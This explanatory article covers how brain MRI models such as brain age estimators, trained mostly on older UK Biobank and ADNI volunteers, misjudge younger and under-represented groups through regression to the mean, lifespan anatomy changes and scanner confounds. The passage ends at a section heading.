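# Brain-imaging AI trained mainly on older adults: how well it works for other ages and populations

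## What do AI models of brain structure do, and whose scans are they trained on?

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses strong magnetic fields and radio waves to make detailed pictures of soft tissue. The standard MRI scan for brain anatomy is T1-weighted, which shows white matter as bright, grey matter as darker, and the fluid in and around the brain as nearly black. In UK Biobank, a very large British study, this scan takes just under five minutes and produces a three-dimensional image of more than 13 million voxels, or cubes, each a millimetre across (Littlejohns, Holliday and colleagues, 2020, *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants*).

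Radiologists read brain scans by eye, and researchers used to outline brain regions by hand to measure them. Software now does much of that work. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (Ghamizi, Kanli and colleagues, 2025) lists eighteen tasks for it, from drafting radiology reports to removing blur caused by head movement. Questions about age and ethnicity have centred on four kinds of model: those that estimate a person's age, outline brain regions, give a diagnosis, or give a centile for a brain measurement.

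A brain age model estimates a person's age in years from a brain scan. Developers train it on scans of healthy people whose ages they know, adjusting its internal settings until its estimates come close to the true ages. One public example, BrainAgeNeXt, works directly on the whole three-dimensional image. Since the person's age is already known, the useful result is the model's error, called the brain age gap, which is the predicted age minus the chronological age. If a woman of 60 receives a prediction of 66, her gap is +6 years, and her brain looks older than she is. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* (Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce, 2026) tested four public models on 1,634 people from four studies. It found larger gaps in patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment (a loss of memory or thinking that falls short of dementia) than in cognitively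 normal people of the same cohort. But a gap of +6 could mean either that the brain has aged faster or that the model overestimates age by six years for people of that kind, and the gap alone doesn't show which. Much of the trouble with skewed training data comes from this ambiguity.

Segmentation models label every voxel in a scan, for example as grey matter, tumour or hippocampus (a structure central to memory). FreeSurfer, a software package that neuroscientists have used for more than two decades, does this for the whole brain, and other models use its output. The ENIGMA research consortium's brain age model estimates age from 77 FreeSurfer measurements rather than from the image itself, so segmentation errors affect its estimates. The measurements are the volumes of seven deep structures, the thickness and surface area of 34 regions of the cortex, the size of the lateral ventricles (the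 large fluid spaces in the middle of the brain) and the total volume inside the skull. Skull-stripping, the earliest step, which removes the skull from the image, also affects age estimates. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce could not obtain the skull-stripping tool that the makers of another model, DeepBrainNet, recommend, so they compared substitutes and kept the one that gave the smallest age errors.

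A disease classifier returns a category, or the probability of one. A typical one is trained on scans of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people to tell the two groups apart, largely by the shrinkage of the hippocampus and the thinning of the cortex. Researchers often score classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Brain scans suit some questions much better than others. In *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis*, Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2025) trained networks on UK Biobank brain scans for several tasks. The networks reached an AUC of 1.00 within that study for telling men from women, but only 0.57 for detecting heart attack, stroke and related conditions.

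A reference chart works like the growth charts that paediatricians use for height. BrainChart, for example, takes a person's age, sex and tissue volume and returns a centile. Someone on the 90th centile for ventricle volume has larger ventricles than 90% of people of the same age and sex in the reference group. The centile is not a diagnosis, and it means little without information about who is in the reference group.

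### Measuring the error

For brain age, two averages do most of the work. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the size of the gaps and ignores their sign, while the mean error keeps the sign. With N people and a brain age gap BAGᵢ for each person i:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |BAGᵢ|

Mean error = (1/N) Σ BAGᵢ

If a model produces gaps of +6, −6, +3 and −3 years for four people, its MAE is 4.5 years and its mean error is 0, so it is imprecise but does not overestimate or underestimate age on average. If all four gaps were +4.5 years, the MAE would be the same, but the mean error would be +4.5 years because the model would overestimate everyone's age by the same amount. The two cases can't be told apart from a published MAE, so a reader who wants to know whether a model is unfair to a group needs the mean error for that group.

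Correlation, usually Pearson's r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether predicted ages rise in step with true ages. A model can have a passable MAE and still have a correlation near zero. A DenseNet trained by Juglan and colleagues had an MAE of 6.31 years on UK Biobank scans, but its correlation with true age was 0.02, so it had learned almost nothing about age. If everyone in a group is between 40 and 71, a model that predicts the middle of that range for everybody is never more than about sixteen years out and is usually much closer. The narrower a test group's age range, the better the MAE looks and the harder it is to reach a high correlation. An MAE from a sample of students is therefore not comparable with one from a sample that spans adult life, even for the same model.

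Segmentation needs a different measure, because its output is a shape. The Dice score takes the overlap between the model's outline A and a reference outline B, doubles it and divides by the combined size of the two:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If the model and a human expert each mark 3,000 voxels as hippocampus and agree on 2,550 of them, the Dice score is 0.85. A one-voxel error at the edge lowers the score more for small or thin structures than for large ones, so scores for different regions are hard to compare. An expert usually draws the reference outline by hand, and experts disagree with one another.

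### Distribution shift

A model learns whatever patterns hold in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between those data and the scans people later use the model on, and it can arise in three ways.

The people a model is used on may differ from those it was trained on. If nobody under 44 contributed a scan, a 20-year-old is outside the training age range, and the model's age prediction will tend to shift towards the average age of the training data (an effect known as regression to the mean). People can also differ from the training group in health, head size and ancestry.

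A scanner's manufacturer, magnetic field strength and sequence settings all affect the brightness and contrast of its images, and researchers call the resulting differences site effects. Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets*, warn that a model trained mostly on German and American scans from Siemens machines may fail on Philips or General Electric scans from a hospital in Brazil or India. This can happen even if the patients' brains do not differ.

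The relation between anatomy and the predicted quantity may also change. The cortex thins during adolescence through normal maturation and in old age through tissue loss, so the same thickness can mean different things at 15 and at 75. The relation can also differ between populations of the same age. The ventricle size typical of 70-year-olds in a prosperous, healthy cohort might be typical of 65-year-olds where high blood pressure is common and often untreated. A model trained on the first group could measure the second group's ventricles perfectly, on a familiar scanner, and still predict the wrong age. Singhal and colleagues argue that ancestry, diet, vascular health and air pollution all shift the normal range of brain structure, although their study collects information about datasets and does not measure brains. This form of shift is the hardest to repair because cleaning the images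 cannot remove it. Developers need scans from the new group together with the true ages or diagnoses.

Juglan and colleagues trained their best network to predict age from the brain scans of 34,918 UK Biobank participants at three imaging centres, then tested it on 12,472 from a fourth, in Newcastle. The mean absolute error was 2.66 years and the correlation 0.89. They also tested it on healthy people from three outside collections, restricted to ages 40 to 70 to match the UK Biobank age range. The error rose to between 4.98 and 5.81 years, and the correlation fell to between 0.55 and 0.70. Age range alone cannot explain why the error roughly doubled. Scanner differences are one obvious possible cause, since UK Biobank uses identical machines, software and protocols at every centre, which makes Newcastle an easy test. The outside scans were also prepared with a different pipeline. The ages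 used in training may be another cause. Juglan and colleagues give the UK Biobank range as 40 to 71, but the youngest people in the imaging study were about 44 and the oldest well over 80. The 40-to-71 range looks like ages at recruitment, which was on average about nine years before the scan. If the network learned those ages, part of the drop in accuracy may come from the age labels rather than from differences in brains or scanners.

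### UK Biobank

Between 2006 and 2010 UK Biobank wrote to 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived within 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres in England, Scotland and Wales. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) report in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* that 503,317 (5.45%) joined. Nine per cent of those aged 60 or over took part, compared with 3% of those aged 40 to 44, and people in the least deprived areas were more than twice as likely to join as people in the most deprived areas.

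The imaging study began inviting the same volunteers back in 2014. By early 2020, Littlejohns and colleagues report, 31% of those invited had expressed interest, 71% of these were eligible and booked a visit, and 97% of those who booked turned up, so about one in five of those invited attended. Staff turned away people with unsafe metal implants or certain past operations, and the full protocol also excluded anyone who could not lie still, hold their breath on request or hear instructions. The 100,000th volunteer was scanned in July 2025, according to UK Biobank's *More than 1,300 peer-reviewed scientific papers have been published using imaging data*, and the organisation is asking up to 60,000 people to return for another scan.

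The UK Biobank imaging study includes no young adults, because its youngest recruits were about 40 in 2010. The first 48,000 participants had a mean age of 64 when scanned. *Associations and interactions between APOE e4 genotype and lifestyle*, a genetic study that used the data as of September 2023, reports an age range of 44 to 85 for 71,091 attendees. Reference charts that use these scans inherit this range. For example, *Unified Multi-Cohort Harmonisation and Normative Modelling of Neuroimaging Data via Hierarchical GAMLSS* uses 51,608 UK Biobank participants aged 44.6 to 83.7 and a Leipzig cohort mostly aged 40 to 79.

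The full UK Biobank cohort is closer to the country's ethnic make-up than the group who had scans. Fry and colleagues found that 94.6% of UK Biobank participants were white, compared with 94.5% of the same age group in the 2001 census and 91.3% in the 2011 census, so the study was fairly close to the country at recruitment. Only 3% of the first 48,000 people scanned had a non-white background, half the share among participants who had not been scanned. Among 100,000 people scanned, 3% would still be about 3,000, more than many specialised studies include, but the label "non-white" combines groups with little in common. The whole cohort of half a million includes 1,574 people who described themselves as Chinese and 236 who described themselves as Bangladeshi. If one in five of the Bangladeshi participants had a scan, there would be about 47 of them in the imaging data.

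UK Biobank volunteers are also healthier than the general population, which epidemiologists call healthy-volunteer bias. Among men aged 45 to 54, Fry and colleagues found that 15% smoked, against 22% nationally, and 4.6% reported cardiovascular disease, against 10.9%. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate was 46% lower than the national rate in men and 56% lower in women. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* compared participants with the census and found that 4.4% of participants rated their health as poor, against 9.3% of the eligible population, even though participants were about three and a half years older.

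The volunteers who were scanned are healthier than UK Biobank participants as a whole. Lyall, Quinn and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank*, compared the 47,920 people who had been scanned by January 2021 with the roughly 450,000 who had not. At recruitment, those later scanned were less deprived, slimmer and less likely to have diabetes or heart disease, and they scored better on reasoning tests. Most of the differences were small (about a fifth of a standard deviation for deprivation). The largest was in reasoning, at over a third of a standard deviation.

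Fry and colleagues defend UK Biobank by arguing that a study need not be representative to show how an exposure relates to a disease, since smoking damages the lungs of volunteers too. This holds for much epidemiology, although Lyall and colleagues found that the links between heart disease or diabetes and some cognitive scores were weaker in the scanned group than in the rest of the cohort. The argument does not work well for a brain age model or a reference chart, because these compare people with a norm. If unusually healthy volunteers set that norm, an ordinary British person of 65 may look slightly abnormal. Statisticians can correct part of this bias by giving extra weight to the kinds of people who rarely volunteered. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* shows that such weights lower the mean age in 2011 from 59.5 to 56.2, close to the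 55.9 of the eligible population. Weighting cannot make up for ages that are missing from the data, such as 25.

### ADNI and the other Alzheimer's datasets

Research on disease classifiers relies on a different collection, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). This American public–private partnership began in 2003 to test whether repeated MRI, other scans, biological markers and cognitive tests could together track mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's disease. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core* reports 2,482 participants over five waves of recruitment, aged 50 to 91 when they joined, with a mean age of 72.9. Only 37%, or about 900 people, were cognitively normal; 46% had mild cognitive impairment and 17% had dementia.

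ADNI recruited participants through online advertisements, local radio and newspapers, and e-mails to registries of people interested in research, rather than by sampling a population. *Tackling a Major Deficiency of Diversity in Alzheimer's Disease Therapeutic Trials* reports that participants in the study's third phase were 89% White, 5% Black, 8% Hispanic or Latino and 3% Asian, and that only 15% had twelve years of education or fewer. The percentages add up to more than 100 because Hispanic participants are also counted by race. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce, who took their largest test set from the same phase, put each person in a single group and so had 954 White, 83 Black, 69 Hispanic or Latino and 17 Asian participants. The two descriptions are compatible, but they show how much ethnic percentages depend on the way researchers count. With only 17 Asian participants, an average error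 for that group will be very uncertain, even before patients are removed to leave only healthy volunteers.

Singhal and colleagues cite a review by Borchert and colleagues of 255 studies that applied AI to images of brain disease. About 71% of the studies used ADNI, and no other dataset appeared more than five times. Participants in American Alzheimer's imaging research more broadly are also mostly White. *Quantification of race/ethnicity representation in Alzheimer's disease neuroimaging research in the USA*, a systematic review, found a median of 88.9% White participants across 719 studies that recruited their own participants, and 84.2% across 44 shared databases. The median share of Asian Americans in the 719 studies was zero.

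Singhal and colleagues identified 24 Alzheimer's datasets that researchers can download or apply for, and checked the documentation of each by hand. An age range was available for 21 of the datasets, but ethnicity for only 12. Nine of those 12 were more than 80% White. American institutions led 16 of the 24. Where other groups appeared in large numbers, they tended to make up a whole dataset. For example, J-ADNI, the Japanese counterpart of ADNI, is entirely Asian, and BrainLat, from Latin America, is entirely Hispanic or Latino. When these are combined with American data, ethnicity, country and scanner vary together, so a model cannot easily separate their effects.

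The survey's unusual search method affects its totals. Singhal and colleagues found the datasets by questioning five chatbots in March and April 2025, and the chatbots favoured famous American collections. The best chatbot returned 20 of the final 24 datasets and the worst returned two. They acknowledge that the search missed several cohorts with more varied participants, including HABS-HD, an American study of health disparities in ageing. The totals are therefore a better guide to the data a developer is likely to come across than to the data that exist. The search is less likely to explain the gap in reporting, which comes from the datasets' own documentation. For half of these datasets, outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether a model's training data included any Black or Asian participants.

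### The skew differs from model to model

Some models of brain structure are trained on younger people as well as older adults. Developers of brain age models have often pooled UK Biobank with studies of children and students, and the age mix depends on which datasets they combine. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce describe the training data of the four public models they tested.

| Brain age model | Training sample | Age range | Main sources or concentration of ages |
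|---|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA | 2,188 | 18–75 | The consortium's own data |
| DeepBrainNet | 11,729 | 3–95 | UK Biobank, SHIP and PNC contribute most |
| Pyment | 53,542 | 3–85 | Peaks near 20 and between 50 and 70 |
| BrainAgeNeXt | 10,051 | 5–95 | Mostly adolescents and young adults, fewer people around 70 |

SHIP is a population study of adults in north-eastern Germany, and PNC is a Philadelphia study of children and young people. Three of the four models have stated age ranges that cover almost the whole of life, but these ranges give little indication of how many people of each age were scanned. Pyment's training data include many scans from people around 20 and 60 but far fewer from ages in between, such as 38. BrainAgeNeXt, unlike UK Biobank, has relatively few older adults, the group for whom most clinicians would want a brain age. The network of Juglan and colleagues was trained only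 on UK Biobank, so its training data include no young people.

Anyone using a public model therefore needs a histogram of its training ages, which papers report less often than the minimum and maximum. Ethnicity is even less well documented. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce could give age ranges for all four models, but only one of their own four test sets, ADNI, had ethnicity labels.

### Why some groups rarely reach a scanner

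Money explains much of whose brains get scanned. An MRI scanner costs about a million US dollars per tesla, the unit of magnetic field strength, according to *Modality-level obstacles and initiatives to improve representation* (Margolis, Nelson and colleagues, 2025). A standard 3-tesla research machine therefore costs around three million before maintenance. It weighs between five and eight tonnes and is fixed in place. Poor regions have almost no scanners, and the few they have usually belong to large hospitals that need them for patients. The amount of MRI research a country produces follows its economic conditions. National funders also pay for national cohorts. UK Biobank recruits through the British health service, and ADNI recruits from clinics that are mostly in the United States.

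Children are also harder to scan. A small child cannot consent, so a parent must decide, and some parents expect sedation or restraint, which hospitals sometimes use for scans. Margolis and colleagues stress that research teams do not sedate children for scans. They wait for the child to fall asleep naturally, which often means a night-time visit, with travel and care for siblings to arrange. Children born early or on the autism spectrum may find the scanner's noise unbearable. Adult volunteers for UK Biobank, by contrast, book a daytime slot and lie still on request.

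MRI safety rules also exclude people unevenly. Metal beads in the hair, earrings that cannot be removed, pins in a head covering and some tattoos can keep a child or the accompanying parent out of the scanner room, and such items and tattoos are more common in some communities than in others. (The frequent complaint that equipment does not suit thick or tightly coiled hair is about caps that record electrical brain activity, not MRI.) Moshirian Farahi and Cénat (2026), in *Racism and alterations in brain structure and function*, add that many studies use homogeneous samples and seldom report race, and that there is too little funding to do better.

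Mistrust of medical research, which has historical causes, is another common explanation. Margolis and colleagues accept that it matters but cite studies in which people from marginalised groups were as willing to take part as anyone else once researchers recruited them equitably. If that is right, much of the shortfall comes from who is invited and how easily they can accept, both of which recruiters can change. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative‐4 (ADNI‐4) Engagement Core* describes ADNI's attempt to do so, a recruitment drive for the study's fourth phase aimed at ethnic minorities, people with less schooling and people in rural areas.

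Cheaper scanners may do more for children and for poor countries. Portable scanners with a field of 0.064 tesla, about a fiftieth of the usual 3 tesla, can be taken to a bedside or a village clinic, and Margolis and colleagues report early evidence that they work in the Global South. Their images are noisier than 3-tesla scans and have different contrast. If an infant's only scan came from such a machine, it could add a new age, a new population and a new kind of image to the training data all at once, and researchers would struggle to tell which of the three caused an error.

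## Why does a model trained mostly on older adults misjudge younger brains?

A brain age model trained on people in their sixties will usually overestimate the age of a healthy 25-year-old. At least five mechanisms can contribute to this error. They have different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean would occur even if brains changed at a steady rate throughout life and all scanners produced identical images. It happens because developers usually train models to minimize the average squared difference between predicted and true age.

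A simplified model shows why. Suppose the ages in the training data follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation T. Suppose also that all the information about age in a scan amounts to a single number s, in years, equal to the person's true age plus random noise e with standard deviation N. The noise covers measurement error and ordinary differences between people of the same age.

A model could simply report s, and its errors would then have a standard deviation of N. It can do better by using the training ages too. If a scan gives s = 85 and hardly anyone in the training data was that old, the person is probably somewhat younger, with noise that happened to push s upwards. The best prediction therefore lies part of the way from s to the training mean:

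prediction = m + k(s − m)

For a person of age a, the error of this prediction is (k − 1)(a − m) + ke. Because age and noise are independent, the average squared error over the training data is

(1 − k)²T² + k²N²

A lower k reduces the error that comes from noise but pulls people further from their true ages. The total is smallest when

k = T² / (T² + N²)

The average gap for people of age a is (1 − k)(m − a). Since k is always below 1, this average is positive for ages below the training mean and negative for ages above it.

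If a training set has a mean age of 64, like UK Biobank's imaging group, a spread T of 7.5 years and noise N of 5 years, then k = 56.25/81.25 = 0.69. The model predicts an age of 64 + 0.69 × (25 − 64), or about 37, for an average 25-year-old and about 75 for an average 80-year-old, though neither brain is abnormal. If the training ages instead have a mean of 50 and a spread of 20 years, with the same noise, k rises to 0.94 and the prediction for the 25-year-old falls to about 26.5.

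The developer of the first model would not notice the problem by testing it on more volunteers of the same ages, because the pull towards 64 reduces the root mean square error in that group from 5 years to about 4.2. In *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, Lee and Chen (2024) prove that shrinking unbiased predictions towards the mean lowers the squared error, provided that the shrinkage is not too strong. They also simulated the effect with several common methods. With no pull, a plot of predicted against true values has a slope of 1. In one of their tests, the slope was 0.61 for kernel ridge regression and 0.25 for a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Constraining kernel ridge regression to remove most of the pull raised its error on new data from 0.54 to 0.64.

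*Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* (Treder, Shock and colleagues, 2021) proves that for ordinary least squares, the simplest kind of regression, the correlation between age and the brain age gap in the training data is never positive, and is zero only if the fit is perfect. *Estimation of brain age delta from brain imaging* (Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2019) adds two causes that the simplified model leaves out. Many methods keep the model's coefficients small to avoid fitting noise, which flattens the predictions. Studies also recruit within fixed age limits, which distorts the fit in a similar way.

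Smith and colleagues also consider scans that contain no information about age. In the simplified model, k is then 0, everyone receives the prediction m, and the gap is m − a, which depends only on the person's age. Anything else that changes with age, such as a memory score, would correlate with this gap even though the scan contributed nothing. *Current challenges and future directions for brain age prediction*, a review of work on children and adolescents, gives the same warning about links between the gap and cognition or mental illness.

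The pull depends on the ages in the training data, and it also occurs in models trained on young people. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* describes a model for people aged 7 to 20 whose uncorrected predictions had a slope of 0.77 and an intercept of 3.16 years. Its predictions would average about 8.6 for 7-year-olds and 18.6 for 20-year-olds, with no average error near 13.7, close to the middle of the age range. The model centred on 64 would instead predict about 34 for a 20-year-old. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) found the same dependence in a controlled experiment on skin images. Age errors were high for the youngest patients after training mainly on older ones, and for the oldest after training mostly on younger ones.

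Training ages often form several clusters instead of one bell curve, and predictions are then pulled towards the nearest cluster. Pyment's training data included only 147 people aged five or under, and its earliest cluster is around age ten. *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function* (Cheng, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applied Pyment to Singaporean children aged 4 to 11, and the model tended to predict an age of about ten for all of them.

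If regression to the mean is the cause, the gap should fall steadily with age and cross zero near the average training age. The fall should be steeper for less accurate models, and *Local Brain-Age* reports this as a common pattern. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce found the strongest drift in ENIGMA, the least accurate of their four models, whose predictions tend towards 40 to 60. A wider spread of training ages and a cleaner age signal should both help. Developers can also rescale the predictions afterwards. In the simplified model, dividing the pull by k recovers s, so the correction works perfectly on average, but only because the model assumes that s rises by one year for every year of life. A correction estimated on people over 44 must assume the same about people of 25, and brain anatomy does not change that way.

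### Growth and decline

The best evidence on how brain anatomy changes over a lifetime comes from *Brain charts for the human lifespan* (Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2022), the study behind the BrainChart tool. It combined 123,984 scans of 101,457 people, aged from 115 days after conception to 100 years. For each sex, it fitted one curve for the typical size of each tissue and another for how much people vary around it, adjusting for differences between the more than 100 contributing studies. The tissues reach their greatest size at very different ages.

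| Measure | Age at peak (years) | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Average cortical thickness | 1.7 | Declines through later development |
| Cortical grey matter volume | 5.9 | Falls in a nearly straight line |
| Cortical surface area | 11.0 | Closely follows the volume of the whole cerebrum |
| Volume of the whole cerebrum | 12.5 | Closely follows surface area |
| Subcortical grey matter volume | 14.4 | Declines from adolescence |
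| White matter volume | 28.7 | Declines, faster after 50 |
| Ventricle volume | None in early life | Grows until 2, stays level until 30, then grows slowly until a steep rise from the fifties |

Different parts of the cortex also reach their peak volume at different ages, from about 2 to 10, with areas that handle basic sensation peaking first and frontal and temporal areas later. Growth is fastest early in life. According to *Multiscale brain development across the human lifespan*, grey matter volume increases by about 97% in the first year after birth and white matter by about 93%.

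The order of the peaks is probably more reliable than the exact ages. The statistical interval for the peak in cortical grey matter is only 5.8 to 6.1 years, but earlier studies with smaller samples and narrower age ranges put the peak two to three years earlier. The estimated age evidently depends more on the choice of sample than one would expect from such a narrow interval.

These curves cause different problems depending on which tissue a model relies on, and white matter is the clearest case. Among people over 44, less white matter generally means greater age, and a model trained only on them will learn that rule. A 15-year-old also has less white matter than a 29-year-old, but because it is still growing, and the model will mistake this for ageing. As the teenager gains white matter, this part of the age estimate will fall. A volume slightly below the peak fits a person of about 20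 and a person in middle age equally well.

Cortical thickness and cortical grey matter are safer, since both fall from early childhood onwards. A model that has learned "thinner means older" from older adults will at least place a 10-year-old and a 30-year-old in the right order. Ventricle volume is almost no guide to age between 2 and 30, because its typical value hardly changes over those years. If the model in the worked example used only the ventricles, and its signal s stopped changing below the age of 30, it would predict an age of about 40 for both a 5-year-old and a 30-year-old.

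If this mechanism is at work, errors in young people should not follow the straight line that regression to the mean predicts. Children of different ages should receive similar estimates, or estimates in the wrong order. Rescaling cannot fix this, because no formula can separate a 20-year-old from a 45-year-old with the same estimate using that estimate alone. Their scans usually do differ, since the 20-year-old tends to have a thicker cortex even when the amount of white matter is the same. A model can learn to use such combinations if its developers train it on young people's scans labelled with their ages, and if it is flexible enough to fit relationships that change direction with age.

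### Useful features differ by age

A network trained on older adults may also have learned to rely on the wrong regions for younger brains. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Pyment separately on Singaporean adults aged 55 to 88 and on the children, then used guided backpropagation, which works backwards from the network's output, to find the voxels that most influenced that output. In the older adults, seven of the fifteen most influential regions lay near the lateral ventricles, and frontal areas and other association areas (which combine information from several senses) also contributed strongly. In the children, the areas around the ventricles and most of the cortex mattered less, while white matter, the brainstem and regions towards the back of the brain mattered more.

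This fits the lifespan curves. The ventricles are almost useless as a guide to age in childhood, but white matter is growing quickly. *White matter tract microstructure, macrostructure, and associated cortical gray matter morphology* finds that the volume of most white matter pathways peaks in the early twenties, so pathway size should be a good clue to age at 8 and a poor one at 25. (That work also uses diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue and which T1-weighted models do not receive.)

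Guided backpropagation tends to highlight boundaries between tissues, as Cheng and colleagues point out, so some of the apparent importance of white matter next to the ventricles in the maps may reflect ventricle size. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce traced predictions back to the image with another method and found that the lateral ventricles ranked highest for both networks they examined, even in Polish adults aged 18 to 35. Ventricle volume stays level for most of those years. A network may depend on a region without getting much information about age from it, and the maps show only how much the region influences the prediction.

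In the Singapore study, the brain regions that most influenced the network's predictions in older adults were much the same before and after fine-tuning, but in children they changed. This suggests that the network had to change which features it used for children, not just recalibrate its output. If so, rescaling the output or adding more scans of older adults will not help much. The network would need children's scans, either in its original training or in fine-tuning that reaches the layers that detect features.

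### Variation among older people

Older people may also differ from one another more than younger people do, partly because some have early or undiagnosed disease. Training data labeled as healthy can include such people. Smith and colleagues, for example, kept all 19,000 UK Biobank participants in their analysis because fewer than 10% had a mental health or neurological diagnosis.

In the simplified model, more variation means a larger N and a stronger pull towards the mean. Suppose N is 5 years among older adults but would have been 3 without disease. With the same training ages but no disease, k would rise from 0.69 to 0.86, and the prediction for the 25-year-old would fall from 37 to about 30. In this example, disease among the older volunteers adds nearly seven years to the predicted age of a young person who does not have it.

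However, the evidence that older brains vary more is mixed. Bethlehem and colleagues estimated variation directly and found that only ventricle volume varied most at the end of life. Variation peaked at age 4 in cortical grey matter, in late adolescence in subcortical grey matter and in the thirties in white matter. In UK Biobank, models that predict cognition from brain structure generalised from younger participants to older ones, but not from older to younger. *The role of age in the relationship between brain structure and cognition* (Griffin, Gohil and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a possible reason is greater noise, variability or complexity in the older group.

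The effect of variation in volume on age prediction also depends on how quickly the tissue is changing, because a model has to judge how many years a given difference represents. For illustration, if people of the same age differ by 30 millilitres and the typical volume falls by 2 millilitres a year, the difference represents 15 years. If the volume falls by 6 millilitres a year, it represents 5. The ventricles vary most in old age, but they also grow fastest then, so the two effects partly cancel. Of the five mechanisms, this one has the weakest direct support.

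If this mechanism operates, models trained on carefully screened older adults should overestimate young people's ages by less than models trained on unscreened ones. Besides screening, another remedy is to let the model's estimate of noise change with age, as Bethlehem and colleagues do in their reference charts. Collecting more scans from the same older population would make the estimate of the variation more precise but wouldn't reduce the variation.

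### Age and scanner

A model trained only on UK Biobank can't learn much about age from the scanner, because the study's scanners are identical. The risk arises when developers add younger people from other studies to widen the age range. Many brain imaging studies recruit within a narrow age range, so in a combined dataset the scanner often indicates a person's age, as Bayer, Dinga and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accommodating Site Variation In Neuroimaging Data Using Normative And Hierarchical Bayesian Models*. *Accelerated brain aging predicts impaired cognitive performance and greater disability*, a study of depression, is an extreme case. The researchers scanned younger and middle-aged adults at Duke and older adults at Vanderbilt, on different machines, and analysed the two groups separately because they could not tell the effects of age and scanner apart.

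A network that can recognise the scanner can use it as a shortcut. For example, a training set might combine students with a mean age of 22 and a spread of 3 years, scanned on one machine, with older adults with a mean age of 64 and a spread of 7.5 years, scanned on another. Although the combined ages cover most of adult life, a network that can tell the machines apart gets its lowest training error by pulling each prediction towards the mean age for that machine. With the same noise as before, a 25-year-old scanned on the older adults' machine is again predicted to be 37, as if the students had never been added. A 60-year-old scanned on the students' machine is predicted to be about 32.

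Networks can recognise scanners. In *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021) trained networks only to predict age, using combinations of UK Biobank, the American OASIS study and Whitehall II, a British cohort. A second network then used the first one's internal features to identify which dataset a scan came from, and was right at least 96% of the time, compared with 33% or 50% for guessing.

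To test what happens when scanner and age are correlated, the researchers removed people from the UK Biobank and OASIS training data until the two age ranges overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years. They then tested each network on people of all ages from both studies. They also tried a remedy called unlearning, which repeats three steps during training. First the network improves its age predictions, then a separate classifier learns to identify the scanner from the network's features, and finally the features change until the classifier can only guess. The version that worked best used only people in the overlapping age range for the second and third steps.

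| Overlap between the two age ranges | MAE with ordinary training: UK Biobank / OASIS (years) | MAE with unlearning on the overlap: UK Biobank / OASIS (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 16.5 / 15.5 | 5.5 / 4.4 |
| 10 years | 9.7 / 13.6 | 3.9 / 4.0 |
| 15 years | 8.9 / 10.4 | 3.8 / 4.0 |

With the full data and ordinary training, the errors were 3.3 and 4.0 years. Smaller training sets cannot explain most of the increase, because unlearning used the same scans and recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy when the datasets' age ranges overlapped by 10 years or more. Some of the gain may have come from giving the two datasets equal weight, which the unlearning method did and ordinary training did not. Even so, the difference is large enough that the scanner shortcut is the most likely main cause.

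The shortcut differs from a simple scanner offset, in which a machine makes every cortex look a little thinner and the model overestimates everyone's age, as happened with the healthy volunteers in *Contributing factors to advanced brain aging in depression and anxiety disorders*. Offsets also affect models trained at a single site. In *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*, Bos, van Nederpelt and colleagues found that three public brain age models gave reliable estimates when they repeated a scan on the same machine, but that differences between scanners persisted in all three. Subtracting a constant for each scanner can correct an offset but not a shortcut, because a shortcut's error depends on how far a person's age is from the ages the network associates with that scanner. Researchers can test for a shortcut by scanning young and old people on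 the same machine and checking whether the estimates bunch together.

Removing scanner information can also remove real effects of age. If one site scanned 20-year-olds and another scanned 70-year-olds, much of the average difference in cortical thickness between the sites comes from age, and a method that makes the sites' averages equal will delete it. When Dinsdale and colleagues applied unlearning to everyone, including people outside the age range the sites shared, errors were slightly larger in every comparison than when they limited it to people within that range. If the sites' ages don't overlap at all, the researchers expect unlearning to remove age information along with scanner information, and the only solution they see is to scan people of the missing ages on each machine.

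Another option is to train a separate model for each site, which leaves no difference between scanners for the model to learn. Da Costa, Dafflon and Pinaya (2020), in *Brain-Age Prediction Using Shallow Machine Learning*, did this for a competition with 2,640 healthy people from 17 sites. The average errors ranged from 1.2 to 9.8 years and rose with the width of each site's age range (a correlation of 0.71), while the number of people at the site made little difference. The low errors are weak evidence of accuracy, because a narrow age range keeps the MAE low even when a model predicts poorly. A model that has seen only people between 20 and 25 also has a very small T, so it will pull its predictions for anyone older strongly towards the early twenties. Training by site removes the scanner shortcut but makes regression to the mean much stronger, and the resulting models are of no use for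 a scanner that was not in the training data.

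## How large are the errors on ages the training data lacked?

To measure these errors, researchers need to test an unchanged model on healthy people of the missing ages, which few evaluations do. The best evidence for adults comes from a comparison of public models, and the best for young children comes from Singapore.

### Adults from 18 to 95

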